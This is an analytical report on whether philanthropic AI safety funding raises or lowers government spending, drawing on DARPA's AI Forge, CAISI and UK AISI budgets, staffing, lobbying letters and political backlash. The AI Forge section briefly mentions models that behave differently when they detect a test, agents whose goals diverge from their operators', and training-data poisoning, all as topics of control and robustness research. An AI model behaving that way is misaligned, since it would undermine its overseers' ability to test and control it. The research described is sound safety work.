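Donors also did not replace everything that a public programme would have paid for. *The radio search for technosignatures* argues that 25 years without federal money largely destroyed the field's research community, and calls for fellowships, university teaching, conferences and equipment programmes. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a NASA workshop report, found that a few established methods with modest private backing dominated the published searches. Over the same period, NASA spent heavily on looking for microbes and founded an astrobiology institute in 1998. A government that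 leaves a field to donors may therefore get a smaller and narrower field than it would have funded itself. This is less of a danger in AI safety, where donors already pay to train newcomers.

### An adviser's argument from private funding

The argument that private money should change public spending has support at the top of the US government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told scientists in May 2025 that growing private funding can make it easier for agencies to "refocus public funds on basic research and the national interest" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences*). He presented this as an opportunity in a period of tight budgets.

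Kratsios was talking mainly about companies. He led up to the remark by saying that industry spends more than three times as much on research and development as the federal government, and funds more basic research than the government funds at universities. He mentioned philanthropy only at the end, as a partner for government alongside industry.

Refocusing also changes what agencies fund, but not necessarily how much they spend. It could reduce funding for AI safety research if officials see that research as the companies' responsibility, or increase it if they see tests for dangerous AI models as part of the national interest.

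The administration was also proposing to cut science budgets. A little over two weeks before the speech, it had published a budget outline that would reduce NASA's science funding by 47%. Kratsios told the audience that more money had not produced more discovery, and that spending less on the right things was far better than spending more on the wrong ones. But he did not give private funding as the reason for any particular cut. If agencies do end up with less money, his one sentence about refocusing is not enough evidence to count the whole reduction as crowding out.

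The speech mattered more as a sign of later policy. Kratsios co-signed the July 2026 budget guidance, which applied similar reasoning to AI. That guidance directly affects budget requests, which a speech may not.

### Whether officials know what AI safety donors give

Neither the speech nor the guidance on AI cites philanthropic money for AI safety as a reason to spend less. Showing that donors are holding back public AI safety budgets would take something closer to Bolden's testimony or NASA's reply to its advisers. For example, a committee could state in a report that it declined to increase CAISI's budget because foundations already pay for AI testing, or a British minister could give the same reason for holding down UK AISI's budget. The absence of such public statements would be only weak evidence against free riding, because agencies can drop a proposal before it reaches a hearing.

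Officials can hold back spending in response to private donations only if they know how much donors give, and they may know little. US statistics on university research have no separate line for AI safety. Charities publish their accounts late. For example, when NASA ended its agreement with the B612 Foundation in 2015, the foundation's latest available fundraising figures were for 2013. Applicants to the National Science Foundation declare their private grants, but officials cannot tell from these how much donors give to the whole field.

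Announced funding gets more attention than the amount actually raised or spent. Lu told the House committee in April 2013 that B612 had raised a few million dollars the previous year, so the foundation had less than 1% of the money it needed when Rohrabacher congratulated it for sparing taxpayers the cost. An official who reads that donors expect to give more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 could make a similar mistake by assuming that all of it will pay for research and arrive on time. Another official may know only that AI companies are rich and spend heavily, and may never have heard of Coefficient Giving. Donors would not have affected that official's decision, even if the official cited private money as the reason for refusing a request.

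Officials' knowledge of private funding probably varies with their jobs. Staff at CAISI and UK AISI work in a small field and are likely to know which laboratories depend on foundation grants. They also want their own programmes to grow, so they have little reason to tell a budget office that donors already fund the work adequately. Budget officials could act on that information, but they oversee many programmes and are less likely to have it.

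## Philanthropically funded researchers and methods in government programmes

An agency can start a research programme only if researchers will apply, the agency can describe problems precisely enough to judge proposals, and earlier results persuade senior officials that the work can succeed. Donors can create all three conditions, but companies or universities might have supported the same researchers, and the agency might have started its programme anyway. AI Forge, a US government programme on subjects that AI safety donors have funded for years, is a good case for checking whether donors made a difference.

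### AI Forge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced AI Forge with the National Science Foundation on 1 June 2026. The programme funds university research on interpretability (working out why an AI system behaves as it does), AI control (ways to keep a system doing what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working properly under attack). CAISI works closely with both agencies, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026).

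The idea comes from the AI Action Plan, a set of more than 90 policy recommendations that the White House published in July 2025. One recommendation was for DARPA to lead a programme on these three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The White House's reason was military: experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* reported.

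In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five in each area, which DARPA published in a guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge*. Some examples are:

- **Interpretability:** identify which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, or find out why an AI agent failed after a long series of actions without looking inside the model.
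- **Control:** build models that recognise when they are unsure and ask a human, or design tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use even if it can tell that it is in a test.
- **Robustness:** limit the damage from training data that an attacker has altered, or keep a group of AI agents working together after an attacker has taken over some of them.

DARPA plans to update the list every six months. Such specific challenges make proposals much easier to judge than a general call for "safer AI" would.

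Each project lasts up to a year and costs between $750,000 and $3 million, or sometimes more. DARPA expected to make several awards a year. First-round applicants could ask for at most $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. That limit covers salaries and overheads but not computing, which applicants estimate separately. Even ten projects at the limit would cost $15 million a year, far less than AI safety donors expect to give in 2026.

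The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition. Each university may submit one five-page proposal per round. A council of the programme's government sponsors invites the best teams to present their ideas in person, then chooses the winners. In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals expects further rounds about every six months.

Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's earlier request for information, which DARPA considers proof of urgent national demand for the programme. The response does show that DARPA should have little difficulty finding applicants. But answering did not commit a university to anything. Each university could also send only one answer, so one with five experienced safety laboratories counted the same as one with none.

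Donors may have helped to produce the experienced applicants, and they also fund places where those applicants hear about opportunities. Matthew Marge's letter to researchers, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026), soon appeared on LessWrong, a donor-funded forum that many AI safety researchers read. Marge manages AI Forge, and the people who posted the letter said they wanted to publicise the programme because it could bring alignment research into government and military use.

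### Signs of donor-funded work

DARPA's guide has no list of references, and its only footnote cites the Action Plan. It doesn't name the eight companies or anyone else at the workshop. Counting citations or participants therefore cannot show how much donors influenced the programme, but the methods DARPA asks for give some indication.

Control has the clearest links to philanthropically funded research. DARPA suggests "representation engineering", changing a model's behaviour by adjusting patterns in its internal calculations. The term comes from a 2023 paper by researchers at several universities and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded heavily. DARPA also wants secure environments for AI agents whose goals may differ from their operators'. It suggests approving the riskiest actions in advance and monitoring the rest afterwards. Redwood Research, another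 nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, pioneered research on safeguards that still work if a model tries to get around them. Redwood may have influenced DARPA, but so may computer security, where engineers have long designed networks that trust no user or device by default. DARPA uses their term for this, "zero trust".

Other parts of the guide draw more on work by companies and governments. DARPA warns that even a small, constant number of altered files in a model's training data can create a hidden weakness. Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had published a study with that result in October 2025. DARPA had also funded interpretability and robustness research long before the Action Plan, through a programme on explainable AI that began in 2017 and one on defending AI systems against deception that began in 2019. It had much less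 experience with control in Redwood's sense.

A single researcher may have received money from all these kinds of funder. David Bau, who studies interpretability at Northeastern University, did some early work at MIT with DARPA support. Open Philanthropy later funded Bau's research on language models, and in 2024 the National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Bau that lets researchers study the insides of large models. The public grant followed the donor's, which is consistent with the capacity argument. But Bau had already been publishing on interpretability for years, partly with public money, so Open Philanthropy's grant probably explains little of the $9 million.

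Bau was also among those who asked the government for a programme like AI Forge. The White House invited public comments on the Action Plan in early 2025. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) responded with *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, which recommended sustained federal funding for interpretability and named the National Science Foundation and DARPA among the possible sources. They argued that the United States could not lead in AI without understanding how its models work. Of the four co-authors, one had a fellowship from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, and another had co-founded a nonprofit laboratory.

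In the same month Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed an interpretability project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. It suggested running the project through defence agencies, arguing that companies were concentrating on commercial uses and the military needed reliable models. DARPA gives almost the same reasons for AI Forge. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank $2.2 million in 2021 and in 2023 another $9.3 million over three years. It classified both grants as innovation policy, so a count of its AI safety grants would leave them out. One of the think tank's founders, Caleb Watney, has since joined Coefficient Giving and says that Coefficient Giving "took an early bet" on the think tank.

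However, several groups can claim credit for the recommendation. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists interpretability and control research among the proposals that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had shared with the administration. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the plan, said in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview in the Institute for Progress newsletter Statecraft, that a few of the roughly 10,000 public comments were extremely useful, but the example Ball gave was about electricity for data centres. Most of the research behind the plan predated Ball's arrival at the White House. The interpretability proposals may have reached Ball in those earlier years, or Ball may have had the idea independently.

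### Military demand, company research and progress in AI

Military demand explains a lot about AI Forge, including why DARPA runs it. The programme's sponsors include the army, navy, air force and several intelligence bodies. Some of its challenges, such as stopping an agent from leaking information between classification levels, have little to do with what safety donors usually fund. DARPA also wants AI systems that keep learning during operations. It says the military benefits outweigh the risks, though some AI safety donors would probably disagree.

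Armed forces have long wanted reliable machines, but this alone does not explain why DARPA asks for representation engineering. Officials could specify that method because someone had already developed it. Without that earlier research, DARPA might have spent the same money on more conventional software testing.

Companies could have supplied much of that knowledge. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have large interpretability teams, and companies took part in the January workshop that set the agenda. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) also shows companies sitting on the programme's scientific advisory board and providing computing and access to their models. An official who wanted to know whether interpretability was worth funding could have asked one of them. This is a strong objection to giving donors most of the credit. Still, donors paid to train some of the companies'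 researchers, so the companies' advice may partly reflect earlier donations.

Progress in AI itself best explains the timing. Marge's slides list increasingly capable models released between January 2025 and February 2026, and include a chart of the computing power used to train models over the past decade. A military that expects to use such models has to decide how far it can trust them. The chart's data come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds. Marge gave the talk two months after the programme's launch, so the chart is not evidence that Epoch influenced the decision to launch it, but it is an example of an official using donor-funded data to explain why the work matters.

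These explanations are compatible. The US government would probably have paid for research on reliable military AI by about 2026 even without philanthropy. Donors more plausibly changed which research it asked for, especially on control. If so, AI Forge counts as crowding in for the field of AI safety, provided DARPA would otherwise have funded something outside that field. Donations could still have had almost no effect on spending on military AI research as a whole.

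AI Forge also provides some evidence against government free riding. DARPA calls the programme's challenges "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer companies no immediate profit. It makes this case without considering whether donors could pay instead, even though donors already fund all three areas. Officials may not have known how much donors give, or may have thought that military work needed public money regardless.

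### Tests that government institutes use

UK AISI and CAISI test AI models themselves, and some of their methods came from donor-funded research. The most detailed account is Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It is the funder's own appeal to other donors for money, so it concentrates on successes.

Coefficient Giving says it supported a Stanford University team that created Cybench, a set of hacking problems for AI models, and also supported LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. Government institutes have adopted both. According to its published results, the US institute used both to test OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Coefficient Giving also says that research of the kind Redwood pioneered now takes place at UK AISI. This claim is well founded, since staff of the two organisations wrote a paper together in 2025 on how a developer could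 argue that its control measures are adequate.

The account also mentions Epoch AI's data, which the British government has cited, and a Georgetown University centre that compiles data on AI and computer chips for policymakers. These examples show that officials use donor-funded work, but they provide little evidence about government spending, because using a report costs a government almost nothing.

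A free test can raise or lower a public budget. Suppose a good hacking test costs $2 million to develop and a government institute has $20 million a year. If donors pay for the test, the institute can spend that $2 million on something else, such as testing more models. This is good for the field but leaves public spending unchanged. If a budget official notices the saving and cuts the institute's budget by $2 million, the response coefficient is −1. The test could also show that a popular model can break into company networks, and the government might then give the institute another $10 million, which would make the coefficient +5.

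The published tests show only that donor-funded work is useful to the institutes. Showing that philanthropy crowds in government spending would require a budget increase that officials linked to a result from one of these tests.

### Staff who moved into government

We can't tell what share of either institute's founding staff came from donor-funded organisations without full staff lists, but the careers of some senior staff are public. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named five people to join the leadership of what was then the US AI Safety Institute. One of them, Paul Christiano, became its head of AI safety. He came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that AI safety donors had supported. The others had mostly worked in government or at universities. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been a White House economic adviser.

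Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, which received large grants from Open Philanthropy. She then worked at OpenAI before joining the government. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had previously worked at OpenAI. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI before starting the nonprofit. The institutes therefore got technical leaders from donor-funded organisations, but all three had also worked at AI companies. Junior staff are more likely to have come through a training programme, but they are harder to trace than senior staff.

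Coefficient Giving funds two of the best-known training programmes. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and reports that 80% of its former participants go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them in the US government. BlueDot Impact has taught more than 4,500 people in online courses, some of whom now work at UK AISI. These figures don't show how many people entered government. The 80% also doesn't measure the training's effect, because people who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety and many would have found a way in without it. MATS could estimate its effect by following the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected.

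In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became UK AISI. The taskforce had not yet hired its researchers, so ministers did not need a supply of recruits inside government before committing the money. That supply did help the taskforce spend the money well and quickly. If the taskforce had failed to hire anyone for a year, the Treasury would have had a good reason to give it less the next time. Donor-funded training may therefore have done more to protect the institute's later budgets than to create its first one.

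### Competition for the same researchers

Donors can also make it harder for public bodies to hire. If a foundation funds a new laboratory with 20 experienced researchers, some of them will come from public institutes or would otherwise have joined one. New researchers take time to train, so in the short run more money mostly increases competition for the people already in the field.

The economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that when the US government spends more on research, scientists' and engineers' pay rises significantly, particularly in specialties close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Salaries account for most research spending, so part of the new money pays the same people more for the work they already do. Goolsbee concluded that studies which ignore this may overstate the effect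 of research spending by 30% to 50%. At those rates, a programme that appears to buy $100 million of extra research buys between $67 million and $77 million.

The rise in pay also leads employers who receive none of the public money to do less research, because they have to pay more for each scientist. Goolsbee had private companies in mind, but a large increase in donations could raise costs for public institutes in the same way.

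A government institute with a budget of $20 million can employ 80 researchers at $250,000 each, including overheads. If donations push up the cost of a researcher by 10%, the same budget pays for only about 73. Public spending has not changed, so the response coefficient is zero, but the government now does about 9% less research. If the government instead added $2 million to keep all 80 researchers, an economist would record crowding in, although the extra money had bought no extra research. Budget figures alone can therefore make donors look more helpful to public research than they are.

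The size of this effect depends on how much donors influence pay, and companies probably influence it much more. In 2025 UK AISI advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000 at the top). The pay cap for most US civil servants is about $197,000 in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, advertised research posts in 2025 at more than $250,000, and Anthropic advertised safety research posts at more than $300,000, excluding equity. A foundation that funds another ten nonprofit posts will hardly change what Anthropic pays.

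However, a researcher who only wanted the highest salary would not be at UK AISI or METR. Public institutes and nonprofits recruit from a smaller group of people who will accept lower pay because they care about the work or want to be independent of AI companies. A new nonprofit laboratory can compete with a public institute for these people much more closely than another AI company can, because it may offer similar work with higher pay and fewer rules. The institute can offer access to classified information and some influence over policy, which the nonprofit usually cannot.

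Public institutes also have trouble responding when competitors raise pay. A company can increase an offer the same day, while a civil service manager may already be offering the top of a fixed pay scale. The institute will then have unfilled posts and may end the year with money left over. If the government bases the next year's budget on what the institute spent, a shortage of researchers can reduce public spending without any official deciding that donors were doing enough.

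AI Forge avoids part of this problem by paying universities, which set their own salaries. A lead researcher has to spend only 20% of their time on a project and can stay in the same job. But only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, so the programme has a narrower choice of leaders than donors do. Other foreign researchers may take part with DARPA's approval. A foundation that hires an American professor full-time may take a possible project leader away from the programme, while a grant to a foreign researcher usually would not.

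Goolsbee's estimates may be too high for junior AI safety researchers. A physicist needs many years of training, while a good machine learning engineer can start useful safety work within months. Experienced people who can lead a team are much scarcer, so the estimates could be too low for them.

Donors can reduce the competition for researchers by paying for training, which increases the number of people a government can hire. Suppose donors spend $5 million to hire 20 researchers for a nonprofit, and eight of them would otherwise have worked for public institutes. Those institutes lose eight recruits. If the donors instead spend the money training 100 people, and ten of them join public institutes only because of the training, the institutes gain ten recruits. The training may take two or three years to help, however, and some of the best trainees will join AI companies.

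## Lobbying for public AI safety budgets, and the backlash

Trained researchers and good tests give an agency something to spend money on, but legislators still have to approve the money. Donors can pay people to lobby for it. Groups that lobby for research on particular diseases have done this for decades, and there is fairly good evidence that it increases funding for the disease concerned. AI safety advocates have lobbied in Washington since 2024 but have achieved much less so far.

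### From a grant to an appropriation

A donor's grant to a policy group mostly pays salaries. The group's staff work out how much an agency such as CAISI could usefully spend, then meet with aides to legislators on the appropriations committees. They collect signatures for a letter to show the aides who else wants the money. They may also draft a few sentences for a member of Congress to submit to the appropriations subcommittee, whose staff decide what goes into the report that accompanies the spending bill. Text they can copy saves aides work, because they handle many requests and few of them know much about AI.

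CAISI's funding depends on this kind of wording. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Both figures come from the explanatory statement that accompanies the act. Congress directed agencies to follow the statement, which makes it firmer than a non-binding soft earmark. But "up to" sets only a ceiling, so NIST could spend $4 million on CAISI and still comply. An advocate might do more for CAISI by getting "up to" changed to "no less than" than by getting a larger figure.

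### What US law allows donors to pay for

Many very rich people give through private foundations, which owe a 20% tax on any money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it. A foundation can still make a general grant to a charity that lobbies, provided the charity decides how to use the money. It can also pay for the non-lobbying parts of a project that includes lobbying. If a campaign for AI testing costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000.

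Charities themselves may lobby within limits. They can choose to follow a formula that lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year may use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying. Social welfare organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, can lobby without limit. Gifts to them are not tax-deductible, and they do not have to publish their donors' names.

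These rules define lobbying narrowly. Asking an appropriator to raise CAISI's budget counts, but publishing a balanced study of what CAISI needs generally does not. Advising DARPA on how to spend money it already has doesn't count either, and neither does answering a committee's written request for technical advice. Donors can therefore fund a lot of work to influence public spending that the tax authorities would not call lobbying, so reported lobbying totals understate their efforts.

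### Lobbying for research on particular diseases

Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat studied lobbying and NIH funding for 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. They estimated that lobbying and the soft earmarks it produced accounted for 3% to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*. Rare diseases receive less than a third of all NIH grants, so even the upper estimate is less than 5% of the total.

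Hegde and Sampat also traced how the effect came about. When patient groups lobbied, legislators put more soft earmarks for those groups' diseases into the reports on NIH's budget. NIH then appears to have responded by inviting proposals on those diseases. Grants for projects that researchers proposed on their own initiative did not change in the same way. This arrangement suits everyone involved fairly well, because legislators influence which diseases are studied while NIH still chooses among the proposals.

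Lobbying worked better when scientists had recently made progress on a disease or when more people were dying of it. Lobbyists may be most persuasive when they have real news to report. But this pattern also makes the estimate harder to trust, since NIH would probably have spent more on those diseases even without lobbying.

*Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (Best, 2012) followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found that those with more advocacy gained more federal money. Each $1,000 of lobbying was followed by an estimated $25,000 more from NIH and the Defense Department the next year, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* If donors paid for the lobbying, the response coefficient for the disease would be +25.

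A coefficient this large may overstate the effect of lobbying, because a disease that is attracting public attention tends to gain both lobbyists and research money. Lobbying expenditure also leaves out much of what a patient group does, such as running awareness campaigns and recruiting members to write to Congress. If a group spent $10 in total for every dollar of lobbying, and all of it contributed to the result, the coefficient on total spending would be +2.5.

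Best found that advocacy also changed how officials divided money among diseases, including those whose patients had no lobby. According to The Society Pages, policymakers had once seen researchers as the beneficiaries of medical research funding, but came to see patients that way. It then seemed natural to ask whether each group of patients was getting its share. Advocates promoted measures for comparing diseases, such as spending per death. Judgements about which patients deserved help also came to matter more, which put stigmatised diseases at a disadvantage.

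Even with better measures, funding did not follow need very closely. Decades after Congress first ordered a review of the question, *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* still found little relation between NIH's spending on a disease and the harm it does.

### Whether medical lobbying raised the total

Both studies compare diseases with one another, so neither can show whether lobbying increased total public research spending. A soft earmark adds nothing to an agency's appropriation. If an NIH institute with a fixed budget puts $5 million into a call for proposals on one disease, other research loses $5 million.

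NIH's total budget rose over the years these studies cover. It doubled between 1998 and 2003, which is about half of Hegde and Sampat's period, so a disease could gain in those years without any other disease losing money. Patient groups may have contributed to the increase. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* describes a kind of bargain in which Congress supports NIH's budget and in return gets some influence over how NIH spends it. On that view, a senator who has secured a call for proposals on a constituent's disease has more reason to vote for NIH's budget the following year.

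This is plausible, but the doubling had many supporters besides patient groups, and NIH's budget has since grown more slowly than the economy even though those groups still lobby. Disease lobbying probably shifts money within NIH's budget more than it increases the total. An AI safety donor may not mind a similar shift, depending on which subject loses the money.

### The letters to appropriators

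Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit led by the former congressman Brad Carson, has organised a letter to appropriators about NIST's AI work every spring since 2024. It led the first with the Federation of American Scientists, just after NIST had asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. ARI's *Policy Memo Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) again urged Congress to grant the request in full, but Congress extended the previous year's budget instead. In May 2025, 24 organisations asked the Senate for the same $47.7 million in ARI's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025).

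Congress then passed the 2026 budget with its $55 million for AI at NIST. In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, MacKenzie welcomed "a major increase" for NIST, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, and recalled ARI's letter. Nearly all of that increase was unrelated to AI. Gates and Szakal (2026) show in *NIST Budget Update* that $663 million of the new total, equal to 96% of the increase, was for projects that members of Congress had requested, such as construction outside NIST. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million, and CAISI's ceiling stayed at $10 million.

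The letter might still have helped to prevent something worse, because the president had proposed deep cuts to science. Any money it saved would count as crowding in. However, Congress also rejected the proposed cuts at NASA and the National Science Foundation, and the House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28. Legislators were restoring science budgets across the board, so the letter was not needed to restore this one.

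On 21 April 2026 ARI and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. They asked for full funding of NIST's work on AI, including interpretability, testing and security, and said it was "imperative" that Congress maintain and increase the 2026 funding levels for NIST and CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) lists everyone who signed. The letter does not say how large the increase should be. That makes it easier to sign, but an aide who agreed with it would still have had to find out how much money to ask for.

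At least seven of the 26 signatories have received philanthropic money for AI safety, directly or through a close affiliate:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded heavily.
- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and EleutherAI, a group that studies and releases open AI models, have both had Open Philanthropy grants.
- Open Philanthropy supported the Institute for Progress, though it classified the grants as innovation policy.
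- The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, has received money from other AI safety donors.
- Donors have paid for particular safety laboratories at the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University.

The two universities would probably like NIST to have more money regardless of who funds their laboratories. ARI matters most because it organised the letter, but as a 501(c)(4) it does not have to disclose its donors. Several other signatories have commercial reasons to want better AI standards. They include the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. These signatories could have sent a letter on their own, although somebody would have had to organise it.

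None of the signatories mentioned how much donors already spend on AI safety, and they had no reason to. An appropriator who relied on letters like this one would not learn that donors spend more on the field than CAISI does, and so could not free ride on their spending.

### What the House and Senate bills gave

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, three weeks after the letter. The table compares that bill with the 2026 budget, the president's request and the Senate bill. The first three rows use Gates and Szakal's figures and leave out the local projects. The Senate figure comes from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary that does not separate local projects or give an amount for CAISI.

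| | NIST laboratories ($m) | NIST total ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | 843.9 | 1,183.9 |
| President's request for 2027 | 729.2 | 854.0 |
| House bill for 2027 | 725.4 | 1,025.2 |
| Senate bill for 2027 | n/a | about 1,100 |

Neither chamber gave NIST as a whole what the signatories had asked for. The House bill would cut the laboratories by 14%, slightly more than the president requested. It would keep $175 million for a programme for small manufacturers that the president had wanted to abolish, and this accounts for the whole difference between the House total and the request. That programme has centres across the country, so members can point to firms in their districts that it has helped, which they can't do for CAISI.

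CAISI has done better with the administration, as the president's request would raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million. The April letter cannot have caused the increase, because NIST and the White House had been preparing the request since the previous year. NIST justifies the increase by citing the AI Action Plan and the need to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse Chinese models. Donor-funded groups may have had some influence on the plan, as with AI Forge.

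The increase would also come out of a shrinking budget. If Congress adopted the House's figure of $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories and gave CAISI $28 million of it, funding for the laboratories' other work would fall from about $833 million to $697 million, a cut of 16%.

Congress had not settled any of this by late November. A temporary measure was funding the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

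Advocates have had a better reception on the House Science Committee, which writes the laws that set up programmes but does not hand out money. In June 2026 it approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI permanently in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members amended the bill to add interpretability research and to have CAISI assess how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Obernolte also proposed authorising $100 million for CAISI but withdrew the amendment, according to House Science Committee Republicans. Chairman Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI's funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments" and promised to work on the number later. An authorisation only permits spending, so CAISI would get none of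 this money until appropriators provided it.

The letters could still be good value. If a $1 million campaign raised from 50% to 60% the chance that Congress gives CAISI the extra $17 million, the expected gain would be $1.7 million, a coefficient of +1.7. But Congress makes this decision only once a year, so nobody could detect such a change, and a donor has to rely on the judgement of advocates who want another grant.

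### The complaint about donor influence

In October 2023, Politico published the best-known account of donors' influence on AI policy, reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of AI fellows in federal agencies and Congress. Some of the fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

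Critics objected mainly to a lack of accountability. Legislators rely on their staff to tell them which problems are serious, and a billionaire's philanthropy was paying some of those staff while also funding research and advocacy on the same subject. Voters had not chosen its priorities and mostly did not know about them. Many critics also thought the priorities were wrong, saying that talk of AI causing human extinction distracted Congress from harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination. Some suspected a commercial motive, because licensing rules could protect leading AI companies from competitors, and Open Philanthropy had personal and financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

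Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected this account, saying that Horizon ran its programme independently and did not use it to promote a policy agenda. Defenders could add that Congress has long relied on outside fellows because it pays for so few experts of its own. Politico reported in the same period that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund a different set of AI fellows in the Senate. Without Open Philanthropy's money, legislators might have taken more advice from people paid by the industry.

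That is a reasonable defence of having fellows, but it does not fully address accountability. A donor does not need to instruct fellows if the programme tends to attract people who already share the donor's concerns. The charge about licensing is less relevant to budgets, because a larger CAISI could test more models but would not by itself stop a small company from competing with Anthropic.

### The House Science Committee's letter

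On 14 December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee, Republican chairman Frank Lucas and senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director about the new AI Safety Institute. The leaders of two subcommittees also signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They supported NIST's work on AI but were worried about how, and how openly, the institute would choose outside organisations to fund, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

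They also wrote that AI safety researchers often cited one another's findings and had not revised their work in response to criticism from outside experts. They wanted NIST to hold the research it funded to normal scientific standards. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* connected the letter to RAND and to effective altruism, the movement that many AI safety donors come from.

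The criticism had some basis, because much AI safety research appeared online without formal review. But computer scientists in other areas also post papers before review, and a test of a new AI model can be out of date by the time a journal accepts it. The committee's request for open competition is easier to defend than its general view of the field. Competition would also have protected donor-funded groups from the suspicion that NIST had picked them because of whom they knew.

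The letter is some evidence against the claim that donors were taking over Washington. Politico reported that the House Science Committee was among the bodies that had employed Horizon fellows, yet the committee's leaders wrote the most prominent official criticism of the field that Horizon's funder supported.

### Later attacks, and whether any money moved

The next public dispute was over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to it because of his links to effective altruism. The Commerce Department appointed him the following month anyway. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign nonprofits were improperly influencing American AI policy. He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which Open Philanthropy had funded.

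The dispute became more partisan in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured stricter AI rules. In October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In November Carson and a former Republican congressman, Chris Stewart, started a rival political network ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Carson was still president of ARI when it sent the April 2026 letter. Appropriators who disliked his election work could have held it against the request for NIST, although the House bill contains no sign that they did.

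Most of these attacks concerned regulation, and they did no visible damage to research budgets. Three months after the Science Committee's letter, Congress for the first time allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute. The same act cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, but there is no sign that the complaint about AI safety awards caused the cut. Sacks himself was one of the three officials who signed the AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI much of the work that the administration now wants to fund.

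The people who complained in 2023 have also not turned against the institute. Obernolte and Foushee both signed the Science Committee's letter. Obernolte is sponsoring the bill to make CAISI permanent, and Foushee proposed adding interpretability research to it. They seem to have meant what they said in 2023, that NIST should award money openly and to good researchers.

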